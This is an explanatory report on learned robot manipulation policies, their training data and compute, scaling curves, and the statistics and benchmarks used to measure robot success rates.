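# Robot capability, compute, data and production: the trends and how robot performance is measured

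## How learned robots work and what is being compared

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance. A second approach, which has spread in recent years, is to train a neural network on recordings of a task and have it produce the robot's movements from live camera images. Forecasts of what such robots will do depend on five quantities: how well they perform, how much data and how much computation went into their training, how much processing power they carry, and how many robots manufacturers build. The last four can be counted, at least in principle, but performance is harder to measure because robotics has no agreed scale of ability, and a robot that folds every towel in one laboratory may fail on a different towel in another.

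### From camera image to motor command

*DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed laundry-folding robot built at the Chinese appliance maker Midea. In each test, a person drops a towel into a basket beside a table. The robot has five minutes to take the towel out, spread it on the table and fold it, and it fails if the towel lands on the floor. It folded all 20 towels, taking two minutes and 26 seconds on average.

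Roboticists call the program that controls the arms a policy. It takes in images from three cameras, a written instruction and the robot's current joint positions, and outputs a batch of movement commands for both arms. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or timeout. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed.

This policy has two parts. The larger part, the backbone, is Qwen3-VL, an openly available model that its makers had already trained on images and text. It has 4.4 billion of the policy's 6.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The other 2.2 billion belong to an "action expert", which combines the backbone's output with the joint positions to produce the commands. It starts with random numbers in place of the commands and refines them over several passes into a smooth movement, a technique called flow matching.

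In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) give timings for an earlier model of the same design, from the company Physical Intelligence. On most of their robots, π0 plans 50 commands at once, enough for one second of motion at 50 commands per second. The robot carries out the first 25 before the policy plans again from new images, so the arms follow a plan based on one set of images for half a second at a time. Computing each plan takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. The Midea robot keeps moving while its policy computes the next plan, so Su and colleagues trained the policy to continue smoothly from the commands already committed.

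A command at this level is usually a target position for a joint. In ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed design from Stanford that the Midea setup is modelled on, a small controller inside each motor compares the target with the joint's actual position and drives the joint to close the gap. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out that this gap also sets the force. If a gripper's target is "fully closed" and cloth is in the way, the motor keeps pushing and the gripper squeezes the cloth.

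The cameras then record what happened, and the cycle repeats. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this cycle from training. New images can change the robot's next movement without changing any parameters. A robot that misses the corner of a towel can reach for it again, but it won't get better at handling towels unless someone retrains it.

A scripted factory arm has none of these components. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The arm can replay stored positions because the production line delivers each frame to the same spot. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned systems, acknowledges that hand-designed systems remain effective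 where engineers can specify the task and its surroundings that exactly. Nobody can write such a specification for a crumpled towel, because it rarely lies the same way twice.

Robot tasks differ in two main ways. The first is whether they involve manipulation, which means handling objects, or navigation, which means moving from place to place. Rivière and Denain found navigation robots in commercial service while most manipulation remained in the laboratory, so a claim about "robots" in general can mislead. The second is how much transfer they require, meaning performance on objects, places or tasks that were absent from the training data. A household robot needs a great deal of transfer, while the welding arm needs none.

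### How a policy is trained

Training usually starts with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the demonstration. In the ALOHA system, the operator moves a pair of small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy them joint by joint. The system stores camera images and joint positions 50 times a second. A person typically performs the task by teleoperation hundreds of times, according to the designer of a set of humanoid-robot challenges interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

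The resulting dataset can be small. *XRoboToolkit* (2025), which describes a teleoperation system, reports a dataset of 100 demonstrations of folding a small carpet, each about 20 seconds long. Together they last about 33 minutes and contain roughly 100,000 moments, each with three images, 14 joint values and the 14 commands the operator gave. Training adjusts the policy's parameters until, given the same images and joint values, it produces commands close to the operator's.

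A well-known weakness of this kind of imitation is that errors compound. A small error moves the arm to a position that no demonstration contains, and the next command is then a little worse. Planning in batches helps because it leaves fewer points at which the policy can drift. Su and colleagues also added corrections to the training data. A person watched the robot work, took over when it got into trouble, steered it back to a sensible state and released control. The whole folding set came to 37 hours, of which only three were for towels. The team collected the towel data last, when the policy could already carry over much of what it needed from shirts, skirts and trousers.

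Most current systems are trained in three stages. First, the backbone is trained on images and text, which lets the policy connect the word "towel" with what the cameras show. Next, the policy is pretrained on a broad mixture of robot tasks, often recorded on several types of robot. Su and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of two-armed demonstrations for this stage, and Black and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours, including their own recordings of 68 tasks on seven robot configurations. The last stage, fine-tuning, trains the policy on a particular task. For π0, this took five hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. Black and colleagues want both pretraining and fine-tuning data because polished demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them has no examples of recovery, while the messier pretraining data has many.

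The contribution of the early stages varies. *HandUMI* (2026) collected towel-folding data with grippers worn on a person's hands. In its tests, π0.5 (a successor to π0) folded no towels in 20 attempts without fine-tuning and seven in 20 with it. A smaller policy trained from scratch on the same recordings folded 12. Twenty attempts are too few to show that the smaller policy was better, but pretraining gave no large advantage there. NVIDIA reported very different results for GR00T 2, a model it announced in November 2026. According to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, GR00T 2 averaged 40% success on 50 tasks that the test robot had never performed, and 95% after five demonstrations of each, which took less than three minutes of data per task.

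### Kinds of robot foundation model

A robot foundation model is a policy pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks or robots. The types of model differ mainly in where that data comes from.

The towel folder is a vision-language-action model. Models of this type start with a backbone trained on images and text, and are trained further to output movements. Lu and colleagues describe most of them as reactive, meaning that the policy maps current camera images to the next commands without explicitly predicting how those commands will change the scene.

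World-action models add that prediction. Some generate future images and commands together, and others generate the images first and then work out which commands would bring them about. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* presents the switch to a video-trained backbone as a way to give the policy a prior sense of how scenes change. These models can also train on film of people using their hands, even though it contains no motor commands. For GR00T 2, 易 reports about 403,000 hours of first-person human video and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation. However, *ZimaBlue* (2026) notes that generating video during control takes a lot of computation and can lower the control rate, and NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* says that training on two-dimensional video can cause a robot to reach too far or not far enough.

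A third source is simulation, which can generate practice without wearing out a robot. Rivière and Denain name Skild AI as a company that pretrains in simulation across many robot bodies. The physics of cloth and contact is hard to simulate well, and developers often add real data afterwards. *FoldNet++* (2026) describes a T-shirt-folding policy trained on synthetic data. The real robot tended to grasp repeatedly at the same spot, so the researchers collected 1,000 teleoperated demonstrations to correct it.

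These labels describe tendencies more than separate categories. NVIDIA calls its earlier GR00T N1 a vision-language-action model, yet trained it on human video and simulated robot data as well as recordings of real robots. General-purpose AI models can now also control robots directly, without a robot-specific network, but they are slow. 易 gives 18.56 seconds for a single inference by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 124 milliseconds for the fast version of GR00T 2.

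### Training compute and onboard compute

"Compute" has two meanings in robotics, and their units are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Onboard compute is the number of operations the robot's own computer can perform per second, often written as FLOPS or "flops".

A standard estimate of training compute is

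training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is one unit of input, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image. The 6 comes from counting. Passing a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (10¹¹) = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

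The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* describes a humanoid that carries a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer rated at 2,070 teraflops, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, it would need about ten days to perform as many operations as the training run. This calculation only illustrates the units, because the rating applies to very coarse 4-bit numbers, which suit running a model better than training one, and chips seldom sustain their peak speed.

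The estimate also assumes that training updates every parameter, which robot developers often avoid. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters, but its developers kept the backbone fixed, computed its outputs once, stored them, and trained only the part that produces movements. Putting 552 billion into the formula would therefore greatly overstate the compute used for robot training. An estimate for a robot model can also include or leave out the compute someone else used to train the backbone originally, and the two results may differ widely.

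### What a forecaster wants to know

For general AI models, forecasters can plot test scores against training compute, as Epoch AI does on its benchmark pages for models with a published compute estimate. With a reliable curve relating performance to inputs, they can project performance from spending, chips and hours of recorded data, which leave records and are easier to project than abilities. Most robot models have used far less training compute than the largest general-purpose models, so if robot performance rises steeply with compute, more spending alone could bring rapid gains.

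The usual candidate for the curve is a power law:

error = a × input^(−b)

Here *a* fixes the starting level and *b* the rate of improvement. Multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the error by another fixed factor, whatever the starting point. A tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by 10^(−b), which is 0.79 when b = 0.1 and 0.32 when b = 0.5. For a hypothetical robot that fails 40% of the time:

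| Exponent b | Failure rate with 10× the data | With 100× the data | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.8% | 25.2% | about 1,000× |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 4.0% | 4× |

If the robot's developers began with 1,000 hours of demonstrations, halving the failures would take 4,000 hours in the favourable case and about a million in the unfavourable one. A seemingly modest difference in the exponent therefore determines whether the recording takes a few months or requires more staff than any laboratory could provide.

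Measuring the exponent on a real robot is hard. Su and colleagues pretrained three versions of their model on 500, 2,500 and 5,000 hours of data, gave each the same shirt-folding data, and recorded failure rates of 45%, 30% and zero. The first two results imply an exponent of about 0.25. A power law with that exponent predicts that the third version would fail on 25% of attempts, or five shirts in 20, but it failed on none. The small number of attempts may have distorted the early results, or failure rates on a single task may not follow a power law. Many studies instead fit the curve to validation loss, which is the model's prediction error on recorded data held out from training. That gives smoother numbers, but nobody knows how much a given drop in prediction error reduces the failure rate on a real task.

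The number of robots is separate from how capable they are. Amazon has deployed more than a million robotic units, most of them with limited autonomy according to Rivière and Denain, and the large majority of industrial robots follow scripted or teleoperated routines. Sales of welding arms could double without any robot becoming more capable. Robots can also improve without growing in number, because a company can copy a good policy onto every compatible robot it owns at almost no cost, while each additional robot needs motors, gearboxes and a factory to assemble them. Growth in one is poor evidence of growth in the other, so anyone estimating how much work robots will do in a given year needs figures for both.

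## How many trials it takes to measure a robot

A success rate from a few attempts is only an estimate of the robot's true rate, which is the share of attempts it would complete over a very long run in the same conditions. Most laboratories stop after 10 or 20 because each attempt occupies a robot and a person. Small changes in how they run the test can also change the result.

### Running a physical trial

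After every rollout, someone has to rebuild the scene. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators at the Toyota Research Institute overlaid the live camera image on a picture of the intended scene and moved the objects until the two lined up. Operators still misplaced some objects, swapped in similar ones or left them out. Soft objects and food were especially hard to reset, and a sliced apple can't be reset at all. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for multi-fingered hands, cites a comparison of one general-purpose policy with its rivals that took more than 2,500 rollouts and 100 hours of human labour.

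Conditions also drift during testing as daylight changes, motors warm up and gripper pads wear down. If a team tests one policy on Monday and its rival on Friday, a change in the laboratory can look like a difference between the policies. AutoEval, which describes an automated test rig, puts the natural variation of robot evaluations at about 10 percentage points either way, though Abuelsamen notes that it gives no formula for this figure.

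A robot's measured success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Operators at the Toyota institute let a robot continue until it succeeded, became dangerous or stopped making progress. On a task of turning a mug the right way up, the best policy succeeded in 88% of real rollouts. When the team applied its simulator's time limit to the same rollouts, the figure fell to 50%. In *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a test of seven policies on 12 tasks, operators used a separate label, "suboptimal", for rollouts that reached the goal with a poor finish. Another laboratory might have counted those rollouts as successes or failures, and would have published a different rate.

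### What a count of successes can show

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of experiments. For success rates, a good choice is the Wilson interval. If a robot succeeds in a share *p* of *n* trials, the interval's ends are

[2np + z² ± z√(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / [2(n + z²)]

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width when every trial succeeds, but this one doesn't. For a perfect record the lower end works out as n / (n + z²).

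The Midea robot folded 20 towels out of 20, so the lower bound on its success rate is 20 / 23.84, or 83.9%. An exact calculation gives 83.2%. A robot with a true success rate of 83% would fail on about one towel in six but still fold all 20 in about one session out of 40.

| Trials | Interval if half succeed | If 80% succeed | If all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 49–94% | 72–100% |
| 20 | 30–70% | 58–92% | 84–100% |
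| 50 | 37–63% | 67–89% | 93–100% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 71–87% | 96–100% |

Intervals this wide can make a scaling curve uninformative. The first two results of Midea's shirt-folding test implied a power-law exponent of about 0.25. With 20 shirts per version, the usual approximation for a ratio of two rates gives that exponent a 95% interval of about −0.26 to 0.77, so the robot could be getting worse with more data or improving very quickly.

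Telling two policies apart takes more trials than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The number of trials for each policy is then about

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and m is their average. For 60% against 70%, this gives 356 trials per policy, the figure that Gao and colleagues also report. At the towel folder's average pace, the 712 attempts would take 29 hours, not counting resets. The gap is squared in the denominator, so telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 trials per policy.

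Starting both policies from the same positions reduces the number of trials needed, because an unusually hard start then counts against both. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs can separate a 50% success rate from a 70% one, compared with 93 unmatched trials per policy. The figure of 57 assumes that the policies get different results from 30% of the starting positions, but the actual share is unknown before the test. In *PhAIL*, a real-robot benchmark of object picking, Arkhangelskiy (2026) estimates that detecting a five-point gap takes 600 to 1,500 matched pairs.

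Very high reliability takes even more trials to demonstrate. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 0.999ⁿ probability of succeeding *n* times in a row, which falls below 5% at 2,995 attempts. Testers therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to say with 95% confidence that a robot is at least 99.9% reliable. If it fails once, they need about 4,700. The towel folder would have to run nonstop for five days to make 3,000 attempts, so such figures come mostly from robots in commercial service.

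Jobs with many steps require such reliability. If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a ten-step job about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete the job 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.5% of the time. Succeeding in 20 out of 20 trials of a single step is weak evidence of that reliability, because it is also consistent with a true success rate of 84%. If every step had that rate, the robot would finish the ten-step job only 17% of the time.

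The multiplication also assumes that the robot gets one chance at each step. If it could notice a failure and try again once, with the same odds, its reliability per step would rise from 95% to 99.75%, and its success rate over ten steps to about 97.5%. Failures may also cluster. A badly placed camera, for example, can spoil several steps of one rollout and leave the others untouched, so the robot would finish the job more often than the multiplication predicts. Testers therefore have to run the whole job to measure how often the robot completes it.

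### The Toyota Research Institute study

Arkhangelskiy calls the Toyota institute's study the most rigorous real-robot evaluation so far. Barreiros and colleagues tested whether pretraining on many tasks helps a robot with a particular one. They trained "large behavior models" on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from public datasets and more than 500 of the institute's own tasks. They then fine-tuned a model for each test task and compared it with the same network trained from scratch on that task alone.

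The tests consisted of 1,800 real rollouts on two-armed robots and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Three of the real tasks, such as placing a kiwi fruit in the middle of a table, were short and had appeared in the pretraining data. The other five were long and new to the models. They included setting a breakfast tray, fitting a rotor to a bicycle wheel, and coring and slicing an apple.

The team ran 50 real rollouts of each policy per task and condition, or 200 in simulation. They grouped the real rollouts into bundles, within which the policies ran in random order from the same arrangement of objects. The operator did not know which policy was running and so could not favour one. A change in the light during the afternoon would affect all the policies about equally.

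Operators also filled in a rubric of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. The "task completion" score was the share of milestones the robot reached, out of 14 for the apple task. Other staff later checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts, some of them from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of cases and with the rubric answers in 6.25%. Errors of that size barely matter when two policies differ by 20 points, but in a test of 99.9% reliability they would far outnumber the robot's own failures.

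Pretraining helped on some tasks but not others. On the five long tasks, the fine-tuned model had a significantly higher success rate than the scratch-trained policies on two and a significantly higher completion score on four. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, it beat them on three under normal conditions and on ten when the team changed features such as lighting, textures and camera positions. It did significantly worse on one simulated task in each condition. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model did not significantly beat the scratch-trained policy on any real task.

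Fine-tuning more clearly reduced the amount of data needed. On the breakfast tray task, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the 229 demonstrations outperformed a policy trained from scratch on all of them. Barreiros and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning requires three to five times less task-specific data overall.

Near a 50% success rate, even 50 unmatched rollouts per policy give only an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 28 percentage points, so a task that showed no significant difference may still have had a sizeable one. The team tested one trained copy of each model, and training the same model again can produce a better or worse policy. After the tests, the team also found a data-processing error in the pretraining. A smaller simulated rerun suggested that the error had made little difference under normal conditions and had slightly reduced the pretrained model's performance under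 altered ones.

The study's absolute success rates are of little use for forecasting, because the team made the tasks hard enough to aim for rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. The comparisons between policies are more informative. Many of the effects were visible only with these larger samples, and the team warns that "there is significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

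### Stopping early and scoring partial progress

A conventional test fixes the number of rollouts in advance. If researchers instead check it after every rollout and stop as soon as the result looks significant, they will report false differences far more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests account for repeated checking, so a team can stop once the evidence is sufficient.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, published one in March 2026. The test keeps a running evidence score, which starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, it multiplies the score by

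1 + w × (new policy's result − old policy's result)

where each result lies between 0 and 1. The weight *w*, also between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier pairs. If the score reaches 20, the team stops and declares the new policy better. When the new policy is in fact no better, the score has no tendency to grow, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20.

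If *w* stays at 0.5 and each trial is scored as a success or a failure, the score grows by half each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails. It halves when the old policy succeeds and the new one fails, and stays the same when they tie. Eight wins in a row for the new policy bring the score to 25.6, so the test could end after eight pairs.

Because a result can be any number from 0 to 1, the method also works with partial progress. A policy that completes nine-tenths of a task before failing then scores better than one that never moves. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed the Toyota institute's five long real tasks and five simulated ones:

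| Rollouts needed | Fixed batch | Sequential, success or failure | Sequential, partial progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The saving of "up to 70%" comes from simulation. On physical robots, the same method saved 43% and a close competitor saved 48%, partly because the physical batches were smaller to begin with. A verdict after 38 pairs saves most of a batch of 200 but less than a quarter of a batch of 50. Scoring partial progress also settled comparisons that success rates could not. On the apple task, counting successes and failures produced no verdict within 50 pairs, while rubric scores produced one after 29. The bicycle task remained undecided with either measure.

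A higher progress score doesn't always mean a more capable robot, however. In *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) report that the policy π0.5 completed 29.7% of simple tasks and only 13.5% of complex ones, yet its average score was 0.39 on the simple tasks and 0.44 on the complex ones. Longer tasks offer more opportunities for partial credit, so progress scores are better for comparing policies on the same task than for comparing results across tasks. They can also hide how a robot failed. In a bowl-stacking test examined in *SPECOLA* (2026), π0.5 failed six times and scored 15 out of 100 each time, although two of those failures were of opposite kinds.

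Arkhangelskiy instead compares the full distribution of completion times. Four policies moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins, and the benchmark counted the time for a lost object as infinite. With 25 to 30 rollouts per object, this comparison distinguished two pairs of policies that success rates at a fixed time limit could not. But two policies' distributions can differ without either policy being better overall. ACT, for example, ranked third on average speed and first on another reasonable summary of the same data. The fastest policy took about seven times as long per object as a person steering the same robot.

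Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed. The method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs a few trials both on the robot and in a simulator, then uses the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated results. This produces a valid interval for real performance. According to Abuelsamen, the method saves up to a quarter of the physical trials when simulated and real outcomes agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

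A sequential test that stops early shows which policy is better but does not measure the gap precisely, and an ordinary Wilson interval is not valid for its results. The test's guarantee also depends on the rollouts being independent. Gao and colleagues point out that trials sharing a setup or an operator are correlated, so 50 of them may carry less information than the formulas assume.

### Counting objects instead of rollouts

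Correlation is most damaging when researchers claim that a robot can handle unseen objects. Suppose a robot tries five new mugs 20 times each, always lifts three of them and never lifts the other two. It succeeds in 60 of 100 rollouts, which gives a Wilson interval of 50–69%. But repeating the attempt with the same mug added no information, so the test sampled only five mugs, and the interval for three out of five is 23–88%.

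Most cases are less extreme. If the robot makes *m* attempts with each object, and outcomes for the same object have a correlation of ρ, then *N* rollouts are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 attempts per mug and a correlation of 0.3, 100 rollouts are worth about 15. Adding mugs improves the estimate much faster than adding attempts.

Abuelsamen calculates that estimating a robot's success rate on unseen objects to within 10 percentage points requires testing about 93 objects. Of the around 40 surveyed papers that state how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer and seven used at least 93. The Toyota study used at least five new versions of each key object in its real-world tests. That is enough to show that unfamiliar objects make a robot perform worse, but not to estimate how well it would handle the full range of mugs in people's kitchens. Claims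 about new homes or new tasks likewise require tests in many homes or on many tasks.

### Reporting standards and what papers disclose

A protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), sets out good practice for physical tests. As Abuelsamen summarises it, researchers should:

- write the success criterion before testing, and have someone else score the results;
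- match the starting conditions, and alternate the policies blind within one session;
- report counts instead of percentages, and show the range of plausible success rates instead of a single estimate.

It sets no minimum number of trials, but its worked example shows why one would be useful. With 20 trials per policy, a policy that leads by 18 points still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one.

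*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) includes a checklist that covers robot time, resets, reruns and the primary and secondary causes of failure. It also recommends that developers separate the trials they used to adapt a policy from those they used to measure it. The paper applies the checklist to one published fine-tuning experiment and finds success rates and rollouts but no figures for adaptation trials, resets or robot time.

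Knowing why a robot failed can change how we interpret its success rate. In one simulated task at the Toyota institute, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded 33.5% of the time. In 89 of the 200 rollouts, the robot never left its starting position. The team's later experiments linked this freezing to motionless frames at the start of the demonstrations, a problem much easier to fix than a lack of skill.

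Practice in 2025 and 2026 falls well short of these standards. Abuelsamen found a trial count in 70 of the 113 surveyed papers. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 gave no count, and where papers stated trials per task or condition, the most common number was ten. The survey may slightly understate how many papers gave a count, since it treated any count it failed to extract as missing. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical and that none included confidence intervals or matched tests. RoboArena, a shared real-robot benchmark, runs thousands of rollouts but also publishes no confidence intervals, according to Abuelsamen.

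*NoTVLA* (2025) reports 20 real trials for each task and method but omits confidence intervals "to keep the reporting compact", while acknowledging that they would be wide. Other papers do better. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) gives every simulated result as a count out of 195 with a Wilson interval, after a person has watched the recording of each claimed success. *Rollout then Recycle* has 29 to 60 real rollouts for every task and policy, and other researchers can rescore its 3,718 released, labelled episodes under their own criteria. None of the eight earlier real-world benchmarks it examined had released labelled rollouts.

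Of the papers Abuelsamen surveyed, about two-thirds of those from 2025 onwards state a trial count, up from three-fifths of earlier ones. But the median has stayed near 20 trials per task or condition every year since 2024, which is too few to detect most of the year-to-year improvements a forecaster would want to plot.

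## Robot benchmarks in simulation and in the real world

A laboratory can measure its own robot well if it runs enough trials. Comparing that robot with another laboratory's, or with last year's, requires a benchmark, a fixed test that everyone runs in the same way. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, no single benchmark has become the accepted measure.

A shared test needs the same task, objects, scoring and robot, and each is hard to standardise with physical robots. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two tests of the same task can differ in object positions, camera positions and lighting. Some benchmarks prescribe these details. FurnitureBench specifies the robot, workspace and objects, and SceneReplica supplies reference images that laboratories use to rebuild each scene. But matching everything across many sites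 is laborious, and *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) adds that even robots of the same model differ because of manufacturing variations.

Scoring also varies. Abuelsamen found one grasping paper that required the robot to hold an object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, and another that required half a second in simulation. Researchers who study turning a cube in a robot hand have mostly inherited the same threshold, an orientation error of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). But one team measures the error only when the policy ends the attempt, so its results cannot be compared with those of a team that sets the stopping time itself.

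### Simulated benchmarks and their ceilings

A simulator avoids much of this, because every laboratory can download the same scene. The software draws what the robot's cameras would see, and a physics engine calculates how the arm and objects respond to the policy's commands. The trial ends when the program detects success or time runs out.

*Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* describes a test in which an arm has 15 seconds to put a box inside a circle. Running 200 rollouts took 38 minutes on eight rented graphics processors and cost $3.49. Physical tests are far slower. In *Practical Imitation Learning in the Real World via Task Consistency Loss* (2022), 480 real rollouts took two robots almost a full day, while 250 simulated robots did the same amount of testing in under ten minutes.

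*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) names LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 as the most common simulated benchmarks in recent work. LIBERO, the usual choice for vision-language-action models, has 130 tasks with written instructions, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Researchers mostly report results on four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 training demonstrations per task.

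LIBERO scores have almost reached the maximum. When *vla-eval* (2026) reran published models, OpenVLA, from 2024, scored 76.2% and π0.5 scored 97.7%, both within a point of the original reports. Recent results listed in *Vision-Language-Action Models* run from 97.1% to 98.6%. At those rates, a model would fail between 28 and 58 of the 2,000 rollouts that *vla-eval* used, so a better model can score only slightly higher. Three models reached this range without pretraining on robot data, so a high LIBERO score no longer shows whether such pretraining helps.

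Scores on the other older benchmarks vary more. In the same reruns, the model X-VLA completed an average of 4.30 out of five tasks in a row on CALVIN. It also scored 94.8% on SimplerEnv, where another model, DB-CogACT, scored 63.5%.

A score also depends on how someone runs the model. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) varied the number of planned movements a robot carries out before the model plans again. On one LIBERO suite, X-VLA succeeded 58.2% of the time with five movements and 93.6% with 25. There is no standard setting. The public configuration of π0.5 uses 50 movements, while the LIBERO example in its developers' code uses five. Two laboratories could therefore report very different scores for the same model.

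### Changing the objects and instructions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test scenes have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as its training scenes, with only slight shifts in starting positions, so a policy can score well by replaying a memorised movement. They tested this on OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all of which score above 70% on the original benchmark. After they moved the objects in one suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it still reached for the dressing.

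*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, with changes to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting pose reducing it most. Rewording the instruction made little difference, but only because the models tended to ignore instructions altogether.

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* cautions that these drops do not prove that models have overfitted to LIBERO. The altered scenes fall outside the training data, so a model may simply generalise poorly. The practical result is similar for a forecaster, because a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen also faces scenes outside its training data.

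Newer results show smaller drops for some changes. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 lost 0.8 percentage points under altered lighting, 10.2 under sensor noise and 10.4 when the researchers reworded the instructions. These figures don't cover changes to the camera or starting pose, which hurt earlier models most. The paper's own model still had trouble with unfamiliar object placements.

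### RoboLab

Yang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, built RoboLab to separate training from testing. The policies learn only from DROID, a public dataset recorded on real robot arms, and then attempt 120 tabletop tasks in a simulator they have not trained in. Researchers can add scenes quickly when scores get close to the maximum. A language model proposes a layout, and the software sends it back for correction if any object shifts by more than about two centimetres while settling.

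Scores were far from that ceiling in the April 2026 results. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts, followed by π0-FAST with 15.5% and GR00T N1.6 with 7.2%. When the team made the instructions vaguer, π0.5's success rate fell to 15.3%. It did much better on counting tasks (65.7%) than on tasks about spatial relations (21.0%). In separate tests on two simple tasks, it succeeded at least 90% of the time under altered lighting but only 60% after the team shifted the robot's wrist camera. RoboLab contains only rigid objects, so it cannot test tasks such as folding towels.

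### A policy that does nothing

Faults in a benchmark can easily distort low scores. In the box-and-circle test, the box starts directly above the circle in five of the 200 scenes. The simulator recorded a success in those scenes after about 0.3 seconds, with both arms still, so a policy that does nothing would score 2.5%. Six evaluations of trained policies produced exactly 2.5% without a real success. For another policy, the faulty scenes raised the success rate from 2.6% to 5%.

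The team left out these five scenes, so its results are counts out of 195. The simulator is the Toyota Research Institute's, but the suite in the institute's published study did not include this task. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) also used a do-nothing policy, to diagnose two defects in how a robot-safety leaderboard detects falls. Testing a do-nothing policy takes very little effort and shows what score a robot with no ability would get.

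### How well simulation predicts real performance

To compare simulated and real results, researchers run the same policies in both settings and calculate the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(R − R̄)(S − S̄) / √[Σ(R − R̄)² × Σ(S − S̄)²]

R and S are each policy's real and simulated scores, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages across policies. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. Researchers often also measure misranking. For each policy, they find the largest real performance gap between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average those gaps.

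Both measures can look good when the simulated success rates are badly wrong. *SimFoundry* (2026), which describes a tool for generating simulated scenes, gives these results for stacking dishes:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation is 0.88 and the misranking score is zero, but π0 fails two out of three stacking attempts in simulation, which does not match its real-world success rate. A good correlation helps a developer choose between policies, but a forecaster cannot use it to predict how often the robot will succeed.

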